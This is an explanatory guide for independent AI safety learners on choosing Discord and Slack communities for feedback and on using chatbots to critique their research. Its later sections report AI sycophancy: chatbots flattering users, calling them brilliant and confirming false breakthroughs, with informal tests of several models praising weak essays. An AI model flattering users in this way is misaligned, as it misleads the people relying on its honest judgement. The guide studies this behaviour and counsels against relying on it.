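# Getting AI safety research reviewed in Discord and Slack communities

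## What chat communities offer someone learning AI safety research alone

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the experimental work needs little more than a rented graphics processor and a model that anyone can download, so people can do it without a position at a university or company. Independent learners, who have no supervisor, employer or training programme reviewing their work, often bring their questions and results to chat communities on Discord and Slack.

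Someone learning AI safety research alone may finish a weekend project with a chart that appears to show something, but know nobody who can say whether the result is right, whether another researcher has already published it, or whether it deserves another month of work. *Some advice on independent research* lists "some way of evaluating and correcting their own research" among the requirements for working alone, a skill that seldom comes naturally.

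A learner needs criticism from people who know enough to object, and friendly readers do not necessarily provide it. *Research Without Permission* is a first-person account by a career changer who posted essays on the newsletter platform Substack while she applied for jobs. Her readers encouraged her, but nobody challenged a premise, and she could not tell whether she was making sense. She then started posting the same ideas in AI communities. This is one person's experience, and her subscribers had no particular reason to know the field.

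### An example: probing a model for truth

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) calls the field unusually easy to learn alone because teaching material is plentiful and experiments are cheap and quick. Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors newcomers through MATS, a research training programme. One starter project he suggests is repeating an earlier paper's "truth probes" on a newer model.

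A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. To build one for truth, the learner collects statements labeled "true" or "false", feeds each to the model and records the activations at one layer as a vector *h*. Training then looks for a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* such that *w · h + b* is above zero for true statements and below zero for false ones. Even if the probe correctly classifies 94% of statements it has not seen, the model may not have an internal representation of truth.

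The conclusion needs a baseline, a simpler method that the new method must beat before its result counts as evidence for it. If 90% of the test statements are true, guessing "true" every time scores 90%, four points below the probe. If the false statements contain the word "not" more often, a classifier that counts words and never uses the model's activations might also reach 94%. Nanda advises comparing a method with the alternatives people would plausibly use, and putting as much effort into tuning those alternatives as into tuning the new method.

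### Where the conversation happens

A Discord community creates its own server, with text channels for written conversation and voice channels for calls. The equivalent on Slack is a workspace. A channel is a running stream of messages on one subject, and in a busy channel a question scrolls out of sight within hours. Threads keep the replies together under one message. Slack's *Use threads to organize discussions* recommends them for going into detail without cluttering the channel. On Discord, a thread closes by default after three days without activity, but a new message reopens it. Three days is short for research, since answering a reviewer's question may mean rerunning an experiment. A direct message goes privately to one person or a small group.

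Every full member of a Slack workspace can find, read and search the messages in its public channels, but the rest of the internet cannot, according to Slack's help pages. Some servers are more open. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a research group that consists entirely of a Discord server anyone may join. It has general discussion channels and project channels, where the members of a research project run and discuss it in view of everybody else. The paper compares the server to a laboratory in which visitors can walk the halls and listen. Many visitors only read messages without posting, which is called lurking. The paper also acknowledges that openness carries a risk of scooping, in which others publish an idea or finding before the people who had it first, often without crediting them.

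### Quick replies, close readings and peer review

Feedback can mean a quick reply, a close reading or formal peer review. A quick reply is a chat answer from someone who has looked at the message but hasn't worked through the write-up, code or data. A close reading is a review by someone who has worked through the whole write-up and, where needed, the code and data. In formal peer review, a journal, conference or workshop picks reviewers who read a submitted paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it.

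Someone replying quickly about the truth probe might ask, "What fraction of your test set is true?" A close reader would open the dataset and might notice that the learner made every false statement by inserting "not" into a true one. Peer reviewers would also ask whether the paper adds enough to earlier work on probes to be accepted at the conference.

Chat channels mostly produce quick replies, and formal peer review is a less reliable source of careful feedback than a newcomer might assume. Nanda notes that workshops have a much lower bar than the main conferences, and that conference decisions are noisy. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second, independent committee would have rejected half of the papers selected as spotlights. He also says his own field cares less about peer review than most academic subfields do. The hard part for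 an independent learner is therefore finding a competent person to read the work closely, whether through a conference or not.

### What a mentor does, and how much of it a channel can do

People training in research ordinarily learn from a mentor. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, based on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, describes a shortage of senior people able to supervise. It reports that each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Nanda, who was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made when he began supervising, lists what a good mentor contributes. Little research has looked at whether chat communities can provide any of these things, so the judgements below are mostly inferences from how chat works, with some support from what organisers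 report.

Channels are best at pointing learners to the literature. Like a mentor, a large group collectively knows the relevant papers, the standard baselines and what others have already tried, and a member who recognises the question can reply with a title in a few seconds. The learner can then open the paper and see whether it fits. If nobody names an earlier paper, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

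People in a channel can partly take over the job of attacking results. Nanda gives an example of the kind of flaw they could look for. RMU, a method for making a model unlearn knowledge, supposedly depended on finding a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Follow-up work found that a random direction did equally well, because what mattered was adding a vector large enough to break the model. "Did you try a random vector?" fits into a chat message, but somebody still has to think of the question and run the test. Phang and colleagues argue that open projects get quality control from their audience, citing the open-source maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". But the maxim assumes that people read the code, and most people who pass through a channel see only the message. Nanda also suggests asking an AI system to attack the argument, with a prompt designed to counter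 sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or praise the person asking), though he expects that it probably won't work.

Chat communities can also help with part of the writing by showing whether a summary is clear. Nanda warns that authors always overestimate how clear they are, because they have spent weeks on the project. People in a channel haven't, so if three of them misread a two-paragraph summary, the learner has found a real problem. But help turning experiments into one coherent claim supported by evidence has to come from someone who has read the draft.

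Nanda says a learner may not recognise some missing skills as skills. Members of a channel can spot these gaps only from what the learner posts. An experienced member may see from a code snippet that its author has never learned to vectorise a loop, but nobody will see that the author never reads the raw data, because the message doesn't show it.

Chat communities are a better source of research ideas than one might expect, mainly because a learner can join an existing project instead of inventing one. At EleutherAI, members start projects and recruit volunteers for them. Members can also talk someone out of a bad plan. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* advises the author's past self to start with projects of one or two months, rather than six or more, and to have senior researchers or the community approve them first.

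Deciding which experiment to run next is harder for a channel, since it depends on what the learner has already tried, how much compute they have and what they want to show. A learner can reasonably ask a channel to choose between two specific controls, but "what should I do next?" is usually too open-ended for chat. Nanda says that people prone to overthinking benefit from being able to defer to a mentor, whereas a channel gives them several opinions, with nobody responsible for any of them. One newcomer commenting under Nanda's post described getting much less done after following links between articles that each recommended a different direction. Conflicting advice from a channel could easily have the same effect.

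Nanda considers telling people to abandon a project one of the most valuable things he does for those he supervises. A chat channel is a poor substitute for a supervisor here, because the advice has to come from someone who has watched the project stall and is willing to press the point. A learner can still use his rules of thumb, which are to try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and to seriously consider another project after two days. He also suggests working in sprints of one or two weeks and changing projects at the end of each, unless the current one is going really well.

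Chat communities can provide some accountability. Nanda mentions keeping a research log in a Slack or Discord channel, and EleutherAI's project channels also serve as an informal newsletter for other members. These readers may help some people keep going, but they aren't expecting the next update the way a supervisor expects a meeting. Phang and colleagues report that their own volunteers often stop participating or deliver late.

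References are the one thing that chat replies cannot provide. MATS Research found that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked directly with someone, together with an endorsement from a person whose judgement the employer trusts. Good answers in a channel provide neither, but a joint project that starts there can provide both if a known researcher takes part. Phang and colleagues say they have seen people with little computer science and no research background become core contributors or project leaders within weeks. This is the organisers' own anecdote, and they don't say how many people joined without making similar progress.

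### Which skills a quick reply can help to train

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether one has done well, and advises learning the fast ones first.

| Time until feedback | Skills Nanda places there | What a channel can add |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiment code; interpreting a single experiment | A fix or a rival explanation to test the same day |
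| Days | Understanding concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Explanations, things to look at next, reports of where a reader got lost |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue; recognising a bad idea without running the project | Opinions, mostly from people who have seen a fragment of the work |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | Other people's ideas, and the reactions to them |

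Replies further down the table take longer to check, and the person replying needs to know more. Nanda describes a common mistake, feeding a chat model text in the wrong format. This can make the model perform only somewhat worse, so the mistake goes unnoticed while it corrupts the results. Someone who once made the same mistake can recognise it from a few lines of code. The learner changes the format, reruns the experiment and knows within the hour whether the advice was good. But a learner who follows advice to drop a research direction may never find out what it would have yielded.

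However, the fast skills include some slow ones. Nanda counts interpreting a single experiment as a matter of minutes or hours, but the slow skills include spotting some of the subtler bugs and noticing when a result only seems to support its conclusion. Anyone can learn to read the truth probe's accuracy score in an afternoon, but learning to check whether the probe works on sentences containing "not" takes longer. A channel helps with that only if someone there already has the habit.

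Research taste is intuition about which ideas are promising. A beginner commenting on Nanda's post asked how to judge, before running any experiments, whether a question breaks new ground or merely confirms the obvious when a literature search has found nothing. The reply was that this is a matter of taste, which improves with time, and that beginners should not worry about it yet. A learner with a mentor can develop taste faster by privately rating a list of ideas out of ten, comparing the scores with the mentor's, and asking about every large difference. A channel is poorly suited to this exercise because a different person, with different standards, may answer each time.

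Someone who only lurks can still practise critiquing research. Nanda recommends reading a paper's introduction, stopping to predict the methods and results, and then comparing. A lurker can do the same with a searchable archive of other people's review requests by reading the posted result, writing down an objection, and then opening the thread. Phang and colleagues say that researchers on their server share half-supported conjectures and negative results more readily than in traditional settings, so the archive contains material that published papers usually leave out.

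Nanda lists online communities as places to find collaborators, which he considers much easier than finding a mentor. He suggests posting work for feedback and then sending a direct message to the people who engage with it.

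## Choosing a server or workspace

In September 2025, Nanda listed three interpretability communities: the interpretability-general channel of the EleutherAI Discord, the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord, and the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack. He doesn't rank them or explain how they differ, although they suit quite different people. Learners who work on other parts of AI safety, or who are new to machine learning, can also consider the AI Alignment Slack, the Discord server for Rob Miles's AI safety YouTube channel, and the Discord server of Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere.

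Most public information about these communities comes from their organisers, who want people to join. The closest thing to an outside view is Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory that also covers online groups. Its editors rate how active each group is, but they give EleutherAI, the AI Alignment Slack, Rob Miles's server and the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord the same top rating, "very active", so the ratings don't help anyone choose between the four.

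### The EleutherAI Discord

EleutherAI started in July 2020 with a half-serious message on somebody else's Discord server. According to EleutherAI's *FAQ* from October of that year, Connor Leahy linked to a new paper and suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money", and Leo Gao replied "this but unironically". With Sid Black, they opened their own server the same month to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The founders didn't expect to get very far (EleutherAI, 2021), but the volunteers released increasingly large models, and the group became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. They study, among other things, how a model's internal structures develop and how to build safeguards into models that anyone can download.

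Anyone can join EleutherAI's server, and when the group announced that it was becoming an institute, it said it had no intention of restricting access. Phang and colleagues explain that there is no formal membership, and people are members if they consider themselves members. Discussion is public by default, and only a few channels for administration and moderation are private. Other groups with a public server may do some of their research elsewhere. According to Phang and colleagues, LAION, a group known for its image datasets, had a public Discord server but did a substantial part of its research on a second, private one.

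A newcomer to EleutherAI's server may find it hard to tell what role someone has, because EleutherAI doesn't distinguish strongly there between employees, volunteers and researchers from other institutions. In 2020 some core contributors' names appeared in purple or green, and newcomers can check whether name colours still mean anything. By the time EleutherAI became an institute, Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, an alignment company, so the names in an old paper or blog post are a poor guide to who will answer today.

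The *Eleuther FAQ* calls EleutherAI's server "not really a place for beginners to learn about ML and AI". It invites beginners to lurk and points them to a channel of links to friendlier servers, such as those of fast.ai and LearnAITogether. EleutherAI's home page also asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". The 2020 FAQ already sent basic questions elsewhere, though it welcomed beginners to talk about subjects they knew.

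An independent learner with a finished experiment falls somewhere between a complete beginner and an established researcher. EleutherAI's request for "research-level discussion" leaves room for interpretation, but it reads more like a standard for the message than for the person who posts it. "What is a linear probe?" clearly belongs on another server, but "My truth probe scores 94% and a word-counting baseline scores 91%. Is there a standard control for negation?" is a research question, even if the person asking started learning three months ago.

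Lurking there has led some people to join the group's work. In the 2021 retrospective, Eric Hallahan, then an undergraduate, describes himself as a lurker who stayed because it couldn't hurt. About five months later he was helping to develop the group's model-training software and writing papers. The retrospective quotes people who stayed, though, and nobody has counted the lurkers who left. EleutherAI also runs the Summer of Open AI Research, a five-week online programme with mentors for people with little research experience. For them, it is a more direct way in than the general channels.

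### The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord

The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord began in 2023 for people who couldn't get a place at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research projects. The camp's most popular project that year, on how transformers (the networks behind most language models) carry out search, was the first choice of 46 applicants, far more than one team could use. The server's founder had heard that a shortage of project proposals was one of the camp's main constraints, and he thought many interpretability projects needed only basic computer science skills. So he invited people to propose projects and form their own teams, and told them to join even if they doubted they were good enough.

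Someone asked at the time why EleutherAI's busy interpretability channels weren't enough. The founder and others replied that EleutherAI was good for following the field, but that small projects weren't happening there and beginners' questions weren't welcome. The founder would count the server as a success if it led to a few projects that otherwise wouldn't have happened, even if it then died out.

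The server has survived and over 3,000 people have joined, but its organisers aren't satisfied. In an application on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund their projects, Victor and Burny (they give only these names) write that the server has "never been very active for the number of people lurking on it". They run it in their spare time and would like to make a living from it. Victor mentions three years as creator and moderator, so the application must date from about 2026.

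They ask for $100,000 to $180,000 for a year of full-time work ($50,000 to $90,000 each). Part-time work would cost $18,000 to $40,000. They would also accept $10,000 as general support, or as little as $500, which they would mostly spend on compute for members' projects. In return they would lead research projects on the server, organise hackathons and keep the reading group going, which they might otherwise drop when their other jobs got busy. They also plan a newsletter, video explainers, social media accounts and work on a wiki.

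The organisers think the server could fail in two ways. People may not want to use it, whatever happens there, or its events may attract the wrong people, making it busy without being useful or producing good interpretability research. The second problem also matters to learners, because a busy channel can still be a bad place to have a result checked.

The directory's description of the server as "very active" is hard to reconcile with the organisers' complaint. The organisers have some reason to dwell on the problem, since they are applying for money to solve it, but they also see the server every day, and the admission is unflattering. Both descriptions could be fair if the events are well attended and the channels are quiet in between. The directory's editors mention regular project check-ins and reading groups. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Website* describes a weekly reading group,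 possibly one of these, whose organisers invite the papers' authors to take part. For a learner, a session like that may be a better first contact with experienced researchers than a message in a quiet channel.

### The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack

This workspace formed around TransformerLens, a software library for running interpretability experiments on language models. In a later note in *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)*, McDougall (2022) explains why his own Slack group mostly failed and gives the TransformerLens workspace as an example of one that works because its members share one focus.

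In the library's documentation (ecosyste.ms hosts a copy), the developers ask for bug reports and concrete questions about the package on GitHub, and longer discussions in Slack, such as those about supporting an important new use. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub*, from late 2023, lists the workspace as a place to find research collaborators.

There seems to be no reliable figure for the community's size and no stated policy on beginners. Given its origins, its members have probably used the tools themselves. They should be able to judge whether the truth probe's author recorded activations at the right point in the model, and a general AI safety forum could easily miss a mistake there.

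### Communities with a wider scope

The directory's editors call the AI Alignment Slack the biggest real-time online community of people interested in AI safety. Its channels cover general topics, specific fields and local groups. In September 2022, McDougall mentioned that it had a channel for finding study partners. The editors don't mark it as invite-only, as they do a few other groups, including the Slack for people who take BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses. Its breadth is useful to someone who doesn't yet know which part of the field a question belongs to. It also means that many members will know little about any particular technique, so choosing the right channel matters more than on a specialised server.

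Rob Miles makes videos that explain AI safety to a general audience. Members of his Discord server discuss the subject and also write and maintain AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about it. In an early description of the community, in *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, newcomers had to ask an organiser personally for an invitation, but the directory's editors no longer mention this condition. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* invites people to join the server to discuss the site's answers in depth or to help with writing and editing.

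A learner could use the server to test an explanation, such as a paragraph on why a model that represents truth internally might still lie. Volunteers who write answers for the public should be good at noticing where an explanation confuses readers. It is much less certain that they could find a mistake in a probe's training data.

Cohere Labs is the only one of the six with an application process. It says successful applicants receive a link by email within a week. Members propose and lead the programmes, and staff support them once enough people are interested. There are programmes for safety and alignment, for the mathematics of machine learning, for regions such as Africa and Asia, and for beginners (BIRDS, or Beginners in Research Driven Studies). The organisers suggest using the community to get feedback on ideas.

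Its interpretability channel, ML Understanding, is the friendliest to beginners of any described here. The leads promise to cover simple as well as complex concepts, and say "there are no stupid questions". Cohere Labs lists 25 sessions between 27 June 2025 and 8 May 2026, a little more than one every two weeks. The first few covered early studies of circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out a particular task) in an image-recognition model. A beginner who missed those sessions can read the same papers before joining.

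| Community | How to join | Who is there | Size and activity | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI Discord | Open to anyone | Staff, volunteers and researchers from elsewhere | Over 200 active members a month, by its own count | Should mostly read; basic questions belong elsewhere |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Discord | Open to anyone | People looking for projects or a reading group, and many lurkers | Over 3,000 members; quiet for its size, according to its organisers | Welcome since it began |
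| Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack | Invitation link | Users and developers of interpretability software | No reliable figure | No stated policy; some experience with the tools will help |
| AI Alignment Slack | Invitation link | A broad mix, with channels for fields and local groups | Biggest live chat in AI safety, according to the directory | Had a channel for study partners in 2022 |
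| Rob Miles's Discord | Open, it seems; once by personal invitation | Viewers, and volunteers who write for AISafety.info | "Very active", according to the directory | A good place for general questions about AI safety |
| Cohere Labs Discord | Application, then a link within a week | Learners and researchers from many parts of machine learning | 25 interpretability sessions in just over ten months | Encouraged, with their own programme |

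### Why member counts mislead

A Discord member count includes everyone who joined and hasn't left, and most people who lose interest don't bother to leave. When the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord opened in 2023, one commenter put EleutherAI's server at over 22,000 members. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* now reports more than 200 active members a month. The figures are some years apart, and the institute doesn't explain what it counts as active, but if both are roughly right, fewer than one member in a hundred takes part in a given month. Two hundred active members is still a lot for a research discussion, and probably more than the quieter server has among its 3,000 members.

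The number of members online is also a poor measure of how active a server is. Discord shows this number for servers in its public directory. In one snapshot, the server of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had 309 of its 3,682 members online, or about 8%. But people count as online whenever they are using Discord, even if they are talking on another server. Discord also warns that these statistics are approximate and that member counts can be a week out of date.

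Old recommendations also go out of date. The LessWrong Slack, which belonged to an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, had between 1,500 and 2,500 messages a week in November 2019. By April 2024 it had between 0 and 200, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong Slack*. A few old friends still talked there, but the workspace no longer accepted new members, and most of the conversation had moved to other servers.

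A learner can judge a server by the last two weeks of the channel where they would post, starting with how many questions went unanswered. For example, if a busy channel received 40 questions in that time and 22 went unanswered, 45% got a reply. If a quieter channel received 6 and 1 went unanswered, 83% got a reply. Six questions is a small sample, but even with one more unanswered, the quieter channel's rate would be 67%, still well ahead.

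It also helps to read the unanswered questions. If they are all vague, or all ask for help with homework, a careful question may do better than average. It is a bad sign if several are clear, specific and similar to the learner's own. Some answers will have been sent privately, so the count makes every channel look slightly worse than it is.

Next, the learner can look at who answers. If one person writes nearly all the replies in a channel, it may go silent when that person starts a new job. A profile or a quick search will often show whether someone who answers regularly has published research or maintains relevant software. It is fine if they haven't, but if nobody in the channel has done the kind of experiment in question, the replies will have to come from general knowledge.

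The last thing to check is how detailed the replies are. "Cool result, did you try a baseline?" could be a reply to almost any post, but "Your false statements are all longer than the true ones, so try a classifier that sees only the length" could only come from someone who looked at the examples. A channel with two replies like the second in a fortnight is more useful to an independent learner than one with fifty friendly comments.

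### Discord or Slack

Organisers have argued about which platform suits open communities, and the choice affects what learners can find later. In September 2022, McDougall set up the AI Safety Accountability Programme (ASAP), a Slack group for people who hoped to work in AI safety and wanted company while they prepared. Members would post a short progress update, perhaps every two weeks. A commenter on his post asked him to use Discord instead, because Slack's free plan hid messages after three months and the paid plan cost $8.75 per user per month.

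McDougall replied that Discord had worse formatting and no reply threads, which cluttered conversations. Another commenter pointed out that Discord had added threads some months earlier. McDougall said this had moved him towards Discord, but the group voted 14 to 6 to stay on Slack. He was willing to reopen the question if Slack's limit on message history became a real nuisance.

Slack's limit has since become stricter. According to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*, members can view and search only the last 90 days of messages and files. Slack hides anything older and permanently deletes it once it is a year old. Slack used to keep old messages for as long as the workspace existed, but began deleting them on 26 August 2024, according to its *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*. A workspace that starts paying regains access to the past year's messages and files,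 but Slack can't restore anything it has already deleted. In June 2026, the free plan still offered 90 days of history.

A large open group would struggle to pay for Slack. At the price quoted in 2022, a workspace with 3,000 paid members would cost $26,250 a month, or $315,000 a year, which is more than the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord ask for to run their server full-time. Slack offers eligible non-profit organisations a free or cheaper upgrade. If the oldest message a learner can see in a busy channel is about 90 days old, the workspace is almost certainly on the free plan.

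Discord has no comparable limit, so a server's old conversations normally stay searchable. Phang and colleagues consider EleutherAI's searchable history one of its main benefits to newcomers, who can see how earlier projects went before they join one. If a search on a free Slack workspace finds nothing, the subject may still have been discussed more than three months ago. An empty search on an old Discord server is better evidence that nobody has raised it there. Anyone who receives a good answer on a free Slack workspace should copy it into their notes the same day, along with the name of the person who wrote it.

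Entry depends less on the platform than on the organisers. Slack groups usually admit people through invitation links, which can expire. Commenters on McDougall's post repeatedly reported dead links. A dead link doesn't mean that a group has closed, and a polite message to an organiser may be enough to get in. Some Discord servers are selective too, including Cohere Labs and LAION's private server.

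ASAP's choice of platform probably made little difference. McDougall later judged the group mostly unsuccessful, mainly because members had no shared object to gather around and because he had designed the group from the top down instead of letting them shape it. Neither reason concerned Slack's features. Someone choosing a community can look for a shared object, such as a software library, a course or a weekly paper, because it gives members a reason to keep coming back, which means they are around to answer questions.

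### A week of reading before the first post

A learner can settle the choice in about a week by joining two or three of these communities and reading them before posting.

1. Join them on the same day and read the rules. Anyone considering Cohere Labs should apply first, since the link may take a week to arrive.
2. In each, find the one channel where the question would go, and count the answered and unanswered questions of the last two weeks.
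3. Search the server or workspace for the method, the model and the title of the closest paper. Someone may have answered the question already, and if so, the person who answered it is worth remembering.
4. Follow new messages for the rest of the week, and attend a reading group or other event if there is one.

After that, the choice should depend on the kind of question. A bug in TransformerLens belongs on GitHub, and a wider question about how to use such tools belongs in the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack. EleutherAI's interpretability-general channel suits a specific doubt about a result, once the researcher has run the baseline. Someone who wants a partner for a small project can try the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord, which was created for this purpose. Cohere Labs and the beginners' servers that EleutherAI recommends are the best places to ask about an unfamiliar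 concept or a first training script. The AI Alignment Slack suits questions about AI safety outside interpretability, and Rob Miles's server is good for checking whether an explanation makes sense to people who haven't studied the subject.

If the two-week count shows that most questions went unanswered in the server or workspace that is otherwise the best match, the learner should post in the second-best one.

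## Checking with an AI system first, and the rules against AI-written posts

Independent learners should show their work to an AI system before posting it in a server or workspace. The AI can review the whole write-up in minutes, and nobody else sees the embarrassing mistakes. Channel members answer in their spare time, so asking them a question that a chatbot could have settled uses up patience the learner may need for a harder one.

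AI systems are prone to sycophancy, and by 2025 many people had taken a chatbot's praise as proof that they had made a scientific discovery. Forums and preprint servers have since tightened their rules on AI-written text, and the rules affect careful newcomers too. Learners need to use AI systems for criticism and write their posts themselves.

### Asking for criticism

Much of the practical advice comes from a LessWrong post for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025). An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The pseudonymous author has led a team testing whether LLMs can propose and test hypotheses in invented scientific domains.

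The learner should start a new conversation with a model that has never seen the project. After two weeks of help with the truth probe, the chat history will contain many signs that the learner hopes the probe detects truth, and a sycophantic model will go along with that hope. eggsyntax recommends using a completely new account or, failing that, turning off memory, customisation and personalisation. One reader who tried the advice noticed that a "temporary" chat could still draw on the account's saved memories, so the settings are worth checking.

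The model needs the full write-up, the code and some of the data. If the learner pastes in a paragraph saying the probe scores 94%, the model can only comment on the learner's account of the experiment, and a sycophantic reply will build on it. With the test file, it can count how many false statements contain the word "not". A commenter who works on AI research agents at an organisation called Coordinal tells the agents to assume that any surprising result is a bug and to keep debugging until they find it, but says this instruction isn't enough on its own.

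The request should also hide who did the work. eggsyntax warns that LLMs often validate a project when the user presents it as their own. The suggested prompt refers only to "the attached project" and mentions that some people do interesting research with LLMs while others only believe they do. In the comments, eggsyntax suggests describing a finished text as something found on the internet. Another commenter, who was applying for a grant, told the model only that they were "involved in the grant process" and got more useful criticism in a handful of tries.

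For the truth probe, a learner might write: "A researcher claims that this probe detects whether a language model represents a statement as true. I have attached the write-up, code and test set. What are the simplest explanations of the 94% score that have nothing to do with truth, and which experiment would rule out each one?" Asking for rival explanations leaves less room for flattery than asking "Is this convincing?", because a sycophantic model can easily answer that with a yes.

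The prompt in eggsyntax's post is longer. It asks for a 200-word summary of the project before any judgement, so the user can check whether the model has understood it. The model must then maintain several hypotheses about the project, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the project's author.

### Searching for earlier work

"Is this new?" is a bad question to ask a chatbot, because it can give the pleasing answer, "yes", without looking anything up. One of eggsyntax's commenters recommends asking whether there is prior art (earlier work on the same idea) and using a "deep research" mode that searches the web. In this commenter's experience, LLMs tend not to report that a search found nothing, so an empty result is better evidence of novelty than a yes.

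Another reader had drafted a half-joking essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. A third commenter remembered hearing something similar at conferences on ageing, searched for it, and found an article on how ageing may reduce the risk of cancer by limiting cell regeneration. If even a deliberately odd idea had related work, an independent learner's idea probably does too, and the earlier paper may contain the baseline the learner is missing.

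General chatbots sometimes invent references. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and concluded that these tools almost never do, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. He still found small errors in the publication details, and real papers cited for claims they don't support. The learner therefore has to open the closest two or three papers and read the relevant parts. It is also much better to post "I found this probe paper, but it only tests an older model" in a channel than "I couldn't find anything".

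### How much an AI system's verdict is worth

A sycophantic model's objections are more informative than its approval, as a made-up example shows. Suppose learners submit 200 projects, half of them sound and half flawed, and the model approves 95 of the sound ones and 70 of the flawed ones. An approved project then has a 58% chance of being sound (95 of 165), barely better than the 50% it started with. A project the model objects to has an 86% chance of being flawed (30 of 35).

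Now suppose the learner asks for harsh criticism, and the model objects to 95 of the flawed projects and 80 of the sound ones. A project that gets an objection now has only a 54% chance of being flawed, because almost every project gets one. The learner has to test the specific objection. For example, they can check "The false statements are longer than the true ones" in ten minutes, whatever the model's overall verdict.

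eggsyntax advises people to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. One commenter disagreed and thought it better to engage with the model's arguments one at a time. eggsyntax replied that people who have been misled have already had plenty of feedback on the details. What they lack is a judgement of the whole, and without some commitment beforehand they will dismiss an unwelcome one. For someone with a new theory of consciousness, that is probably right. An independent learner with a modest result and a runnable experiment gains more from testing the objections.

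Readers of the post also tried its prompt. One tested it on their own ageing essay with three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, even when used from a fresh account. GPT-5 Thinking spent five minutes on several web searches and was somewhat more critical. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking came closest to the writer's own view. eggsyntax had seen the same problem with Gemini in other cases and planned to stop recommending it.

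Another reader had about 200 kilobytes of what they called "AI slop", which Claude and GPT-5 Pro had written and revised. When asked to compare it with several other texts, including well-known essays, GPT-5 Pro ranked the slop first. The reader then tried a different prompt and got the verdict that a crank had written it.

These were informal tests of two documents, and all the models have newer successors, so the results don't show which model to use today. They do show that the same document can be praised or dismissed depending on the model and the wording, so it helps to ask two or three models from different companies. The learner should take an objection more seriously if two models raise it. Two models agreeing that the work is good is weaker evidence than two people agreeing, since the models may share training data and a tendency to flatter.

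Learners can also test the AI reviewer on their own work. They make a copy of the project, plant five mistakes in it, such as test examples that also appear in the training set, and submit it with the usual prompt. If the model finds only two of the five, its failure to find any in the real version is weak evidence that the project has no mistakes.

If the new model's answer is critical, eggsyntax advises against taking it back to the chatbot that helped with the project, because a model that has misled someone once will probably do it again by explaining the criticism away. Asking the new model how to fix the problems is safer, but that model may also become sycophantic in a long discussion. The learner can start a new conversation after each substantial revision.

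### When an AI system has confirmed a breakthrough

The people eggsyntax had in mind are more misled than a learner with an untested probe. Typically, an LLM has told them that their idea is an important breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with memory switched on. The idea often combines several fields and uses new terminology, and words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent" are common. They have usually published no peer-reviewed work in the area. The LLM may have called them brilliant, assured them that they aren't crazy, or treated their doubts as further evidence that they were right.

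For anyone who recognises this, eggsyntax proposes three steps, starting with the fresh-conversation check. The second is to write down a specific, measurable hypothesis, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, and preregister it, which means publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. The Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research, lets people do this for free. The third step, taken only after running the experiment, is to ask other people for feedback with a short write-up that links to the AI evaluation, the preregistration, the raw data and the analysis. eggsyntax adds that even an idea that passes the first two steps has a good chance of being wrong, because most new scientific ideas are.

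The second step would also help with the truth probe. Before running the probe on sentences containing "not", the learner could write: "If the probe tracks truth, accuracy on negated sentences will stay above 85%. If it tracks the word 'not', accuracy will fall below 50%, because it will label true negated sentences as false." The learner then can't adjust the prediction to fit the score.

Several commenters thought this idea of science was too narrow. Charlie Steiner pointed out that scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment and find simpler explanations for existing results. He thought people who had been misled might feel the standard was there only to win the argument. He would ask whether they know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. He conceded that a preregistered experiment is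 a very good way to convince sceptics who don't want to spend much time on the question. eggsyntax mostly agreed but kept the strict wording, expecting that people who had been misled would take any exception as permission to skip the test.

Steiner's point matters for interpretability, where much of the early work is looking at activations without a firm hypothesis. An independent learner can reasonably bring an exploratory result to a channel if the message calls it exploratory, but a claim that a probe "detects truth" needs an experiment to support it.

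Other commenters raised the question of importance. A count of the people in a classroom is new, correct and easy to check, but no scientist wants it. One, who reviews conference papers, often sees correct but uninteresting results, and the review form usually has a box for this. Another suggested asking the LLM which field considers the problem worth solving, who works on it, and what each of those experts would say. eggsyntax considered importance too subjective for the check. But a channel's members can judge it better than a chatbot can, since they know what they would want to read.

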